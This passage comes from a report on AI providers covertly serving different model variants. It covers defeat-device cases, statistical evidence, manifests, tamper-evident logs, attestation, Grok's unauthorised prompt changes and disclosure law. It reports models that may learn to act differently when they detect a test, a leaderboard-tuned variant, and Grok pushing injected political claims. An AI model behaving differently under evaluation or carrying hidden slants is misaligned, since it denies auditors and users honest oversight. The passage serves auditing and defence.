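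*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) compares Maverick with Volkswagen's cars. Ferrara defines a defeat device in AI by three conditions: something distinguishes a test from ordinary use, the behaviour changes without anyone declaring it, and the change improves the score. He deliberately leaves out intent, so a system can meet his definition without satisfying the third or fourth claim. Maverick meets it only loosely, because Meta had partly declared the change.

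The experimental model was geared towards pleasing voters, and there is no sign that its answers favoured anyone's interests. It also went to the evaluators, while everyone else got the ordinary model. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty worries about the opposite case, in which she gets the ordinary model and someone else gets the altered one.

### What established each claim

| Claim | Volkswagen | Greyball in Portland | Llama 4 Maverick |
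|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs differ | Road tests, by March 2014 | Four cancelled rides, December 2014 | Users' comparisons, April 2025 |
| A distinct variant is the cause | An employee's disclosure, August 2015 | Insiders and documents, March 2017 | Meta's announcement, April 2025 |
| Someone chose it | The company's admission, September 2015 | Uber's account records, April 2017 | Meta's announcement, April 2025 |
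| They concealed the purpose | Emails and interviews, by January 2017 | Uber's admission, April 2017 | Still open to dispute |

In all three cases, the evidence for the second claim came from inside the company. Outside measurements still helped, because the road tests gave CARB something to ask about and CARB had the power to keep asking. The Portland official had a sworn statement about four cancelled rides, but the explanation for them came from a newspaper's sources.

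### How strong the evidence has to be

A measured difference can be far from proof of intent. Suppose, as a made-up example, that users find 1,000 reproducible differences between AI accounts. One is a covert change, and the other 999 come from experiments, rollouts, bugs, local rules and other causes. Before an investigator knows anything else about a particular difference, the odds that it is covert are 1 to 999.

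She then learns something that is ten times likelier if the change is covert than if it is innocent. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | covert) / P(evidence | innocent)

The odds become 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. The probability is so low because most differences with this evidence are innocent. If the evidence appears with every covert change and in 10% of innocent cases, about 100 of the 999 innocent differences will have it, along with the one covert change.

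| How many times likelier the evidence is under a covert change | Probability that the change is covert |
|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 0.1% |
| 10 | about 1% |
| 100 | about 9% |
| 1,000 | about 50% |
| 10,000 | about 91% |

A factor of 999 gives even odds. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not, so a factor of about 1,000 would barely be enough to win. A probability of 95% would take a factor of about 19,000.

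The result depends on the share of differences we assume are covert before seeing the evidence, and nobody knows the real share. If it were one in 100, the same tenfold evidence would give about a 9% chance that a difference was covert, and reaching even odds would take 99-fold evidence. The assumed share should also change with what we know about the company. After Volkswagen admitted to the software in its 2-litre engines, regulators had good reason to suspect its 3-litre engines too. Volkswagen denied on November 2, 2015 that the 3-litre engines had any forbidden software, but 17 days later its subsidiary Audi admitted that they had a defeat device.

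An investigator can reach a factor of 1,000 with three pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds of a covert change by ten, but only if the pieces are independent. Suppose 10% of honest experiments have careless owners who never record a purpose and never switch the experiment off, while all other honest owners do both. If covert changes always lack a recorded purpose and always keep running, each of these facts multiplies the odds by ten. Together they still multiply the odds by only ten, because the same 10% of honest experiments have both. An investigator who multiplied the two factors would get 100 and overstate the odds tenfold.

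### Which evidence helps

Nobody has measured how often warning signs appear in honest companies, so we can't put real numbers into the formula. We can still compare how easily each sign arises innocently.

A consistent beneficiary is a good sign of a covert change because bugs don't usually favour one party. If 20 unrelated answers differ between two accounts and 18 of the differences favour the same oil company, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about once in 5,000 tries. But the answers may share a cause. The company may publish many pages that the search tool ranks highly, or its reports may have been in the training data, just as state media makes some models more favourable to governments. The investigator should name the suspected beneficiary before she runs the test. If she looks through 50 companies afterwards, one will probably seem to have been favoured.

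A variant with *no registered purpose or outcome measure* is also suspicious. Experiments are meant to compare results, so if a company calls something an experiment but never planned to measure anything, the variant needs another explanation. Sometimes there is a good one. An engineer fixing an outage may not write much down, and a version that exists to comply with a law doesn't need an outcome measure. A missing entry is stronger evidence when the company is strict about keeping its experiment registry, the internal record of each test's owner, purpose and dates.

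*Persistence after the stated end* is weaker evidence of intent than it may seem. Uber stopped operating in Portland on December 21, 2014, but the officials' accounts kept their Greyball tags until April 24, 2015, when it started again with a permit. Uber had no rides to deny them during those four months, so although the tags had served a real concealed purpose, they probably remained only because nobody bothered to remove them. An AI company could easily forget an old feature flag in the same way. It would be stronger evidence if a colleague had switched the variant off and someone had switched it back on for the same accounts.

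*Different treatment of known testers* was central to both the Volkswagen and the Uber case, and an auditor can look for it from outside. Officers from Portland's bureau hailed some cars through the app, where a company could recognise the officers, and walked up to others waiting at the airport, where it couldn't. If Uber or Lyft had been sending its best drivers to the officers, the drivers hailed by app would have done better. The bureau found no marked difference between the two groups in how often drivers failed or why, or in their age and experience. It noted that this didn't prove the companies innocent, because "it is inherently difficult to prove a negative."

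An AI auditor can send identical prompts from accounts in her own name and from ordinary users' accounts, then compare the answers. The accounts need the same plan and settings, because a developer may openly give approved researchers a version with fewer safeguards. Her questions may also reveal that she is running a test. Ferrara argues that models can learn in training to behave differently during tests, without anyone intending it. He cites work by Needham and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, meaning that if given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time.

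She can separate the two explanations by checking whether the difference depends on the wording or the account. If a question that sounds like a test gets a cleaner answer from every account, training alone may have produced the habit. If the same words get a cleaner answer only from accounts the company knows to be hers, some part of the system is using information about the account. With memory off and no personal details in the prompt, it is hard to see how training alone could cause that, though a fraud filter could.

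*Internal messages* are usually the best evidence of purpose, especially if they were written before any dispute. But they can be easy to misread. In the Volkswagen email of 2006, an engineer warned colleagues that they could "absolutely not" use the function in its current form. By itself, the email shows that he understood the software and objected to it. Investigators needed the later meetings to show that his superiors went ahead anyway. Messages can also contain jokes and jargon, and people quote them out of context. If one honest project in 200 has a message that looks this bad to an outsider, finding such a message can raise the odds of intent by at most a factor of 200.

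Missing messages are harder to interpret because many companies delete old chats on a schedule. At Volkswagen, employees destroyed files because they expected an order to keep them, and that timing made the gap incriminating.

### The cost of a false accusation

In the made-up example, an investigator who publicly accused a company whenever she had tenfold evidence would accuse about 100 honest teams for every guilty one. Some accusations would name engineers who had only run an ordinary experiment. People would soon ignore her accusations, including the correct ones. A company that gets into trouble over every experiment it documents may also start documenting less.

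Suspicion can also spread to competitors. Portland investigated Lyft too, though nobody had accused it of using anything like Greyball. Lyft denied having such a tool, and the bureau found no evidence to the contrary. The bureau still said Uber had "cast a cloud" over the whole industry.

How sure the investigator needs to be depends on what she plans to do. If p is the probability that the change is covert, acting is worthwhile when

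p × B > (1 − p) × C

where B is the harm she prevents if she is right and C is the harm she causes if she is wrong. If a public accusation would do as much harm to an honest company as it would prevent at a guilty one, she should wait until p is above 50%. Asking the company for an explanation does much less damage. If C is only a hundredth of B, the threshold falls to about 1%, which is roughly what tenfold evidence gives her.

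CARB took a similar approach with Volkswagen. It began with questions and more tests, and threatened to withhold certificates only after the company's answers failed to explain the emissions. A user can't withhold certificates, but she can be careful about which of the four claims she makes. The woman with the carbon-tax question can publish both sets of answers, with the prompts and dates, and ask why the answers on her account keep recommending the oil company's report. She can do this without guessing at anyone's motives, and an honest company can answer her without first defending itself against a charge of fraud.

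## Internal records and technical checks that identify a version

If the woman publishes both sets of answers and asks why hers keep recommending the oil company's report, the AI company can give her a useful reply only if it kept records that show which variant wrote an answer she got three months ago, how her account was assigned that variant, and who agreed to it.

### Naming the version behind an answer

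Suppose every answer comes with a version identifier, a short code that users can copy along with the text. One user's code ends in 81f3 and her friend's ends in 6c0a. The company looks up both codes in its *manifests*, which are signed lists of everything in each variant, including the weights, instructions, filters, settings and flag values. The two manifests differ only in the instructions, so the two accounts were assigned different variants.

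A manifest can identify a huge file of weights in one line by giving its *cryptographic hash*. Like the functions that sort users into buckets, a cryptographic hash turns any file into a number, but engineers design it so that nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 characters whatever the file's size, and changing a single weight gives a completely different hash. The hash identifies the weights without revealing them. But instructions are short enough that an outsider could hash likely wordings until one matched, so the company should add secret random text to them before hashing.

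The company signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

The manifest has to cover the file that runs, which may not be the file the developers trained. Companies often compress a model before serving it, and the compressed file has a different hash. An investigator can check the compression by repeating it, but only if someone recorded exactly how it was done. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examined 198 releases of compressed open-weight models, and none recorded the full build environment. When the researchers followed the published details for four sets of files, they could not reproduce any of the files in one common 4-bit format. After adding two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly.

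### How her account got it

In this made-up case, the exposure log shows that the woman's account got version 81f3 through an experiment called "answer-style-14". The company's experiment registry lists the experiment's owner, its dates and its stated purpose of testing shorter answers on 2% of accounts chosen at random.

The investigator recalculates the woman's bucket and finds that it lies outside the 2%. The flag's history shows that she got the variant because someone added a rule, five days before her answer, that put 40 named accounts into that arm. She was therefore not in a random experiment, despite what the support agent told her. The rule could still have an innocent purpose, such as enrolling volunteer testers, so the investigator has to ask who wrote and approved it.

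A company can require every change to what users get to be approved by two people who didn't write it. They should sign the hash of the manifest and not just a description, because otherwise someone could get approval for one set of instructions and release another. If nobody signed the hash of a released manifest, someone bypassed the process. When the hash was signed, an investigator can ask both approvers what they thought they were approving.

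The value of an approval depends on how carefully reviewers examine the change. Anthropic's bug that erased Claude's earlier reasoning passed several code reviews, even though nobody was trying to fool the reviewers. Companies also need a quick procedure for emergencies, when one engineer may have to make a change alone. Someone could easily use that procedure to avoid the approval rule, so other people should review each emergency change the next day.

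The same records can test the other innocent explanations:

| Innocent explanation | Record to check | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Replay of the question | Her variant recommends the report far more often than her friend's |
| Search results or saved memories | Replay with these swapped | Swapping them makes no difference |
| A/B test | Registry and exposure log | No random experiment covered her account that day |
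| Staged rollout | History of the flag | Her bucket was above the cut-off |
| Local law or an employer's order | Registry entry and the order itself | Other accounts under the same law or contract got the standard variant |
| Server fault | Record of which server answered | Other servers running 81f3 recommend the report just as often |

### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

Anyone who hides a change will probably want to hide the record of it too. A company can make that difficult by chaining the entries in its log together:

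Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ Eᵢ)

Here Eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. Each value L depends on every entry up to that point. If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 10,000, every value from the 500th onwards changes.

Someone who controls the log could recalculate all those values, so the company has to regularly give the latest one to an outsider, such as an auditor. If it does this every midnight, the auditor can detect any later change to the previous day's entries, but the current day's entries can still be changed undetected until midnight.

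The chain can't reveal that an entry was never made, but a receipt held by the user can help. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a way to add signed receipts to existing AI services. The user's software sends a random number with the question, and the service returns a signature that ties both to the answer. If software along the way rewrites the question, perhaps by adding instructions, another signed receipt can record the change.

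Guan says that a receipt doesn't prove which weights ran or rule out a hidden prompt. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party under suspicion. That is true, but the company can't easily take it back. If the receipt also contained the version identifier and the log entry number, the company couldn't later say that the woman had received 6c0a, and a missing log entry would be evidence against the company.

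### Running the question again

The manifests show that the two variants had different instructions, but not whether the instructions caused the recommendation. To find out, the investigator can *replay* the question on the recorded variant. She needs the earlier conversation, the saved memories, the search results and the *seed*, a number that determines all the software's random draws.

An exact match would be convincing, but an honest company may not get one. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) repeated seeded runs on a graphics chip, and 16 of 20 matched the first run token for token. The other four differed, even though the model and input were the same.

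A better check compares the answers one token at a time. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 60% and another 40%, and the software picks the first if its random number is below 0.6. If rounding moves the 60% to 60.1%, the choice changes only when the random number falls between 0.600 and 0.601, about once in 1,000 tries. If different instructions move it to 40%, the choice changes one time in five. Over 100 such choices, rounding would cause an average of 0.1 mismatches, and the different instructions would cause an average of 20.

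To compare a recorded answer with a trusted copy of the model, the investigator has to feed the copy the recorded tokens as she goes, so that one mismatch doesn't change the rest of the text. *DiFR* (2025) does this, comparing each recorded token with the one the trusted copy would choose with the same seed. It could distinguish a model with weights cut to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

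The investigator can then run the question 100 times with new seeds on each variant, swapping the stored search results as well. These are invented counts of how often the oil company's report appears:

| | Her search results | Her friend's search results |
|---|---|---|
| Her variant (81f3) | 41 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Her friend's variant (6c0a) | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The result depends heavily on the variant and very little on the search results, so chance and web search are no longer plausible explanations. If the report had appeared only with her search results, the search tool would have been the likely cause. If it had never appeared, the manifest might not match what ran that day, or a faulty server might have handled her request.

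### What secure hardware can prove

So far the investigator has relied on the company's word that its servers ran what the manifest lists. A *trusted execution environment* can provide independent evidence. It is a protected area of a chip whose contents even the server's owner can't read or alter, if the chip works as designed.

Cai and colleagues explain how to run a language model inside a trusted execution environment. As the machine starts, the processor hashes the operating system. Further checks cover the files on the disk, including the program that runs the model, and that program checks the hash of the weights. The chip then signs a report of these measurements with a key that can be traced to its manufacturer, a process called *hardware attestation*. The program also creates its own encryption key, so users can check that they are connected to it and not to another machine.

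The program has to be public so that people can check what it does, but the weights can stay secret. If they do, outsiders can't compute the correct hash, but they can confirm that the same model name always goes with the same hash. The woman and her friend could each check the report to see whether they were getting the same weights.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost with a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip:

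| Measure | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% |

A busy company would care most about the last row, and 3% is a fairly low overhead. The overhead could be different for the largest models, though, because they run across many chips.

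Attestation moves the user's trust from the AI company to the chip maker. Song points out that users also have to trust the chip's built-in software and its resistance to physical snooping, and that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. This limit is an obstacle for a model like Claude, which Anthropic has run partly on TPUs.

A hash of the weights also can't detect changes to instructions or filters, so the protected program would have to check those too. In the woman's case, the weights were identical and only the instructions differed.

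Even complete attestation would show only that an approved variant ran, not that it is benign. If two people signed 81f3 without noticing a line about the oil company, the chip would still confirm that 81f3 answered her. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which an auditing program tests secret weights inside protected hardware and issues a certificate linking the results to the hash of the weights file. Its example tests resistance to malicious instructions. An auditor could also test for balance on carbon taxes, but the certificate would cover only what the auditor thought to test.

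### Proof without special chips

A provider can also use a *zero-knowledge proof* to prove that a particular model wrote an answer without revealing the model. In Song's system, the provider first publishes a commitment, a sealed record of its weights, hidden instructions and sampling rule. It then produces a proof for each answer, which anyone can check on an ordinary computer. The provider can't switch to other hidden instructions without changing the commitment, so two users could compare commitments to see whether they were promised the same variant. However, the sealed rules could still treat some users differently.

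The system checks only a random sample of the computation. By default, it is guaranteed to catch a provider only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens break the rules. That limit suits catching a company that swaps in a cheaper model, but a single sentence recommending an oil company's report, inserted into a finished answer, would fall well below it. Lowering the limit to 10% means a proof takes about 6.6 times the resources, and a single sentence could still go undetected.

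These proofs are also slow. One for a very small model (0.6 billion weights) took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. In *Seal, Then Sample*, running and proving a single answer from a model with 70 billion weights took 13.9 hours, though checking the proof took only 46 seconds. Companies could perhaps prove a few disputed answers this way, but not millions a day. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that the provider also has to cooperate. Statistical tests are the only method in the survey that a customer can use alone to check which model is running.

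### The change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as ones about business software. Its developer, xAI, said the next day that someone had bypassed the company's code review and made an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement and notes that xAI didn't name anyone or explain how the change got through.

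xAI knew the time to within minutes, so it presumably had some record of edits. Outsiders couldn't tell from the statement whether one employee had acted alone or on someone's instructions. They noticed the change only because Grok brought up South Africa everywhere. If it had affected only some users' questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

This was the second such incident that year. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, according to Fortune (2025). Users could find the instruction because xAI let them see Grok's instructions.

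After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, where people could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks so that employees couldn't change the instructions without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI did start publishing, but not reliably. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend politically correct people. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line had never appeared in the published history. He suggested that xAI publish new instructions automatically whenever it put them into use, instead of by hand. A few days later xAI changed Grok 4's instructions again, and this time it posted the change, as Willison (2025) reported.

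xAI later seems to have stopped publishing changes to its chatbots' instructions. Its GitHub page shows that it last updated the published instructions on November 18, 2025, although it was still updating other projects there on September 10, 2026. By August 2026 it was selling a newer model, Grok 4.6, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026). It is much more likely that xAI stopped posting changes than that it left every chatbot's instructions unchanged for ten months.

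The promise of round-the-clock monitoring also looks weak, because any team that was watching in July was slow to act. The trouble began when an update to other code brought old instructions back into use, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

No public evidence shows whether the promise about reviews was kept. The safety framework that xAI (2026) adopted in June mentions insider threats and limits on staff access, but not the review or publication of instructions.

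A version identifier would have made the promise to publish Grok's instructions easier to check. If each answer had carried a hash of the instructions used to produce it, anyone could have compared that hash with the hash of the published text, and the July gap would have shown up with the first answer. People would still have had to test what the instructions did, because, as Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* warns, the same instruction can have different effects in different models and contexts.

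### Proposals for protecting models from tampering

Banerjee and Aarne recommend several of these controls in their 2026 policy paper. They want more than one person to authorise each release, and someone independent to confirm that the released model matches the authorised one. They say logs should record who approved the model, what tests it went through and how it was meant to behave. They also want companies to keep checking the hashes of the weights they serve, ideally through hardware that staff can't override.

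The hash checks mainly defend against someone replacing the approved weights with a poisoned copy. They don't help if the training data was poisoned, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the main danger. For that, they propose filtering the training data and recording where it came from, but they admit that even extremely accurate filters would let through enough poisoned text to compromise a model. They also briefly propose that providers prove to users which instructions a model is running with. This may be the paper's most useful proposal for differential serving, because changing one group's instructions is much easier than training a separate model for that group.

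The paper has four recommendations for the US government:

- run exercises in which expert teams try to break into AI companies' systems and poison their models
- write voluntary security standards
- set up a centre where companies and security agencies share information about threats
- fund research into detecting and containing subverted models

The exercises seem especially useful here. A team could try to get an unapproved variant to one chosen account and see whether anyone noticed.

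The proposed standards have three levels, based on the strength of the attacker. The lowest is meant to stop attackers with about ten people and up to $1 million, and the highest is meant to stop states that commit 1,000 people and close to $1 billion. This scale doesn't fit a chief executive well, because a chief executive may be able to override the controls without spending anything. Banerjee and Aarne recognise that senior leaders often have this power.

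### Objections to keeping and sharing these records

The people who run a registry can put false entries in it. A chained log reveals later edits, but it doesn't detect an entry that was false from the start, such as an engineer recording the purpose of a covert change as "test shorter answers". To go unnoticed, the false entry also has to be consistent with the other records. If the manifest for that change contains an instruction about an oil company, an investigator who sees both records will notice the mismatch.

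Leaders who control every record could falsify them all, but they would need help. If each person involved had a 10% chance of reporting the scheme, independently of the others, the chance that somebody would report it would be 19% with two people and 65% with ten. In practice, the chances aren't independent, because leaders would choose people they trusted. Requiring a signature from another department, or from someone outside the company, makes it harder for leaders to involve only those people.

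Logging everything people ask a chatbot would also threaten their privacy, but the version log doesn't need to contain the conversations. It can hold an account code, the time, the version identifier and a hash of the question and answer combined with random text that is stored only in the user's receipt. If the woman complains, she supplies the conversation and the receipt, and the hash shows whether she has altered anything. At 200 bytes per answer, a company that gives a billion answers a day would need about 73 terabytes a year, which would fit on a handful of large hard drives.

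Replay is harder to reconcile with privacy because it needs the full text, the search results and any saved memories. The company could let users keep an encrypted copy, which they would hand over only if there is a dispute. Even the bare log can reveal that someone is a government official if it records who received a variant that goes only to officials. The company should therefore restrict access to the log and delete entries after a fixed period that is long enough for people to notice a problem and complain.

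Companies also object that publishing experiments would spoil them, because people who know they are getting shorter answers may judge them differently, and that competitors would learn what the company is working on. A company can avoid most of these problems by publishing only a hash of the experiment's plan at the start and the plan itself when the test is over. Readers can then check the plan against the hash to confirm that nobody rewrote the experiment's purpose afterwards.

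Some details may have to stay secret for longer, and the company can show those to auditors in confidence. xAI (2025) reserved the right to remove material from its safety publications to protect its intellectual property, and said it might give full versions to vetted outside testers or government agencies. Instructions may not need as much secrecy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic has published the instructions for its Claude website and apps since August 2024 and has committed to logging changes to them, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading models. Publishing them doesn't seem to have seriously harmed Anthropic's business, though the published text leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools and doesn't apply to Anthropic's developer interface.

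A six-month delay in publication would do little harm if the experiment only shortened a coding tool's plans. If it slanted answers about carbon taxes in the month before a vote on such a tax, publication would come too late, and an auditor would need to see the test plan while the experiment was still running.

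## What users, customers and regulators must be told

In most cases, an AI company doesn't have to tell users that they are getting a different variant. If it did, the woman with the carbon-tax question wouldn't need hundreds of test answers. Users have few rights to this information, and business customers have slightly more. Regulators can see a good deal if they ask, but the rules mostly cover dangerous capabilities, and a slanted answer is rarely dangerous in that sense.

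### What the consumer terms promise

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside most of Europe, promise 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that materially harm the user. For changes to ChatGPT itself, OpenAI says only that it may make them for reasons such as the "usual course of developing our Services". It could therefore give the model new instructions for a user's account without notice and still keep that promise.

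Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to modify its services "at any time without notice to you", though the company says it will try to warn people before it stops offering a service.

Google (2026) gives American users a bit more, promising "reasonable advance notice" of material changes that make a service worse for them. It makes exceptions for emergencies and legal requirements, so Google could introduce a legally required country version without notice. The promise also applies only if Google decides that a change makes the service worse, and companies usually believe their changes are improvements, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering GPT-4o.

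None of these three documents mentions experiments. Google's French terms come closest (Google, 2024). In them, the company said it had "a rigorous product research program" and considered users' interests before changing a service. French users also had a right to an email describing a harmful change and giving its date, and they could end the contract if the harm was more than minor. Google replaced those terms on July 30, 2026, but its summary for European users lists only a clarification to that part (Google, 2026).

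The terms also make it harder for her to investigate. OpenAI bans users from extracting answers automatically, and Anthropic bans automated access to its consumer products without permission or an API key. If she and her friend each have to collect 700 answers by hand, at one a minute, they will spend more than 23 hours on it between them.

A user who wants to bring a claim against OpenAI will probably have to go to private arbitration, unless she opted out within 30 days of opening her account or uses a small-claims court. She can't join a class action, although an arbitrator can hear similar claims in batches if at least 25 people bring them through the same lawyers. These limits on combining claims matter because one user's answers are weak evidence of a pattern.

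### What business customers can demand

In its business agreement of May 2025, OpenAI promises to email a customer if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that slanted the chatbot's answers wouldn't trigger the email, because a chatbot that recommends one oil company's report can still do everything it did before.

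The same agreement has a more useful clause, a warranty that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. If the documentation says that a snapshot keeps a model's behaviour consistent, a customer who has pinned that snapshot could argue that a silent change to it breaks the contract, but would have to prove that the change happened.

OpenAI gives itself much more freedom with beta services, which it can change at any time without notice. It offers these services for "testing and evaluation", according to its *Service terms* (2026). A "beta" label therefore gives users some warning that a product is experimental, but Anthropic ran its plan-mode test in a finished product that people were paying for.

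Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* give customers 30 days' notice of most changes to the contract, and Anthropic promises to email them when it updates those terms or its main policies. It makes no similar promise in the contract about changes to its models. Its *Service Specific Terms* disclose that some customers may get models or configurations unavailable to others, and Anthropic can change these programmes "with notice, if any". Customers can therefore know that special variants exist, but not who has them or how they differ.

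A customer that wants more has to negotiate for it, for example by asking for a contract that names a fixed version, gives the hashes of the weights and instructions, and requires notice before either changes. The Pentagon, which approves each new Claude model before using it, has something close to this, but a consulting firm with 200 staff probably couldn't get it.

Some contracts also restrict what customers can say. OpenAI's business agreement bars both sides from making public statements about their relationship without permission. Under Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, customers can't disclose a preview product's answers to a third party without Google's written permission. Two customers who suspected they had different variants of a preview product would therefore need that permission to compare answers, though Google may only want to stop people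 from relying on unfinished products.

### What EU law requires

An ordinary user's strongest right comes from consumer law. The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 covers services that people pay for and many they get in exchange for personal data. If a company changes such a service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised, the contract must give a valid reason for the change and the company must inform the consumer clearly. If the change does the consumer more than minor harm, the company must give advance notice and the consumer can end the contract.

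A duty to tell users about modifications to a service could in principle cover a new set of instructions for a chatbot. But it isn't clear whether a two-week test on 2% of users counts as a modification, or whether a general line about "improvements" is enough information. Users also can't easily enforce a right to be told about a change if they don't know it has happened.

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Act allows the European Commission to enforce them with fines from August 2, 2026. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

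Under the EU AI Act, each provider must keep technical documentation of its model up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must also give shorter documentation to companies that build the model into their own products. Users receive neither, and the Act entitles them to know that they are talking to an AI system, but not which version.

The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Companies use its documentation form to list the names of a model's publicly available versions and, where available, evidence of authenticity such as a hash. They must keep old documentation for ten years after the model's release, which could help investigators who start late, but only if they work for a regulator.

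The code has further requirements for models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The company must send the AI Office a report that describes the versions in use, explains how their safeguards differ and includes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model gets before a user's question. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a company to tell an outsider that variants exist.

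A company must update the report when its safety case no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models unless nothing relevant has changed. A slanted instruction could therefore be added and removed between two reports. The company might also leave out a small test because it decides the test doesn't affect systemic risk. The code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, including attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. That might cover a slant that reached millions of voters before a carbon-tax referendum, but probably not one limited to 40 ordinary accounts.

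Under the Commission's guidelines, further training by the same provider generally counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a new variant needs updated documentation rather than a new file. A customer who fine-tunes a model takes on the provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the computing power used for the original training. An insurer fine-tuning a model on a few thousand letters would use far less.

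### What California requires

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law can cover changes made after release, but it doesn't define "substantially modified". A new instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer could reasonably argue that it hasn't modified the model.

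The report covers basic information such as the release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize how they assessed catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. No developer has to report giving different answers to different users.

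SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by their own staff. Developers must report an unauthorised change to a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. The report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Under this rule, a developer would not have to report that a rogue employee had made a chatbot favour an oil company.

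SB 53's whistleblower rules have similar limits. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

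Suppose an engineer on the serving team discovers the rule that put 40 named accounts into the "answer-style-14" experiment. Managing safety incidents isn't her job, and a slanted answer isn't a catastrophe, so SB 53 probably doesn't protect her. California's older whistleblower law may, if she has good reason to think the slant is illegal. It protects any employee who tells a public agency or a manager about something she reasonably believes breaks state or federal law.

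The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people, including contractors, who report breaches of the Act. The AI Office has a confidential channel for such reports. But both help only if the hidden change breaks the Act.

### When silence becomes deception

The engineer's best argument in the United States may be the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, which is the hardest of the four claims for an investigator to establish.

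A case against a company is much easier to make if the company has said something false. If OpenAI quietly broke its promise to mark legally required omissions, the FTC could compare the promise with its models' answers. A company would also be making a false statement if it told a user she was in a random experiment when someone had picked out her account. The FTC sued Volkswagen over this kind of false claim in 2016, for advertising its cars as "clean diesel".

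Complete silence is harder to punish than a half-truth. In a 1984 case about International Harvester, a tractor maker that hadn't properly warned farmers that hot fuel could spurt from its machines, the FTC distinguished half-truths from pure omissions and treated the company's omission as unfair rather than deceptive. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. A burn easily meets that test, but a few slanted paragraphs about carbon taxes may not.

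If the oil company had paid for the recommendations, they would be undisclosed advertising, which the FTC has long treated as deceptive. An undisclosed test of shorter plans in a coding tool would be a weak deception case unless the company had promised that the plans would stay the same.

Users can't sue under the FTC Act themselves. They have to persuade the FTC to enforce it or sue under a state consumer law. If they sue, the arbitration clause in the terms of service still stands in their way.

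| Kind of variant | Who must be told, and what | Trigger | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | EU consumers: clear information about the change. US users: generally nothing | A modification beyond keeping the service as promised | A short test may not count, and users can't tell that it happened |
| Staged rollout | The public in California: a basic report. The AI Office: updated documents, and a report for the most powerful models | A new or substantially modified model | Nobody has to say which users have which version |
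| Country version | The AI Office: the versions in use and their safeguards | A model with systemic risk | Users have only company promises, such as OpenAI's |
| Customer version | The customer: whatever the contract requires. OpenAI's business customers: an email | For the email, a material loss of functionality | A slant needn't reduce functionality, and the customer's own staff may hear nothing |

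### The argument over consent

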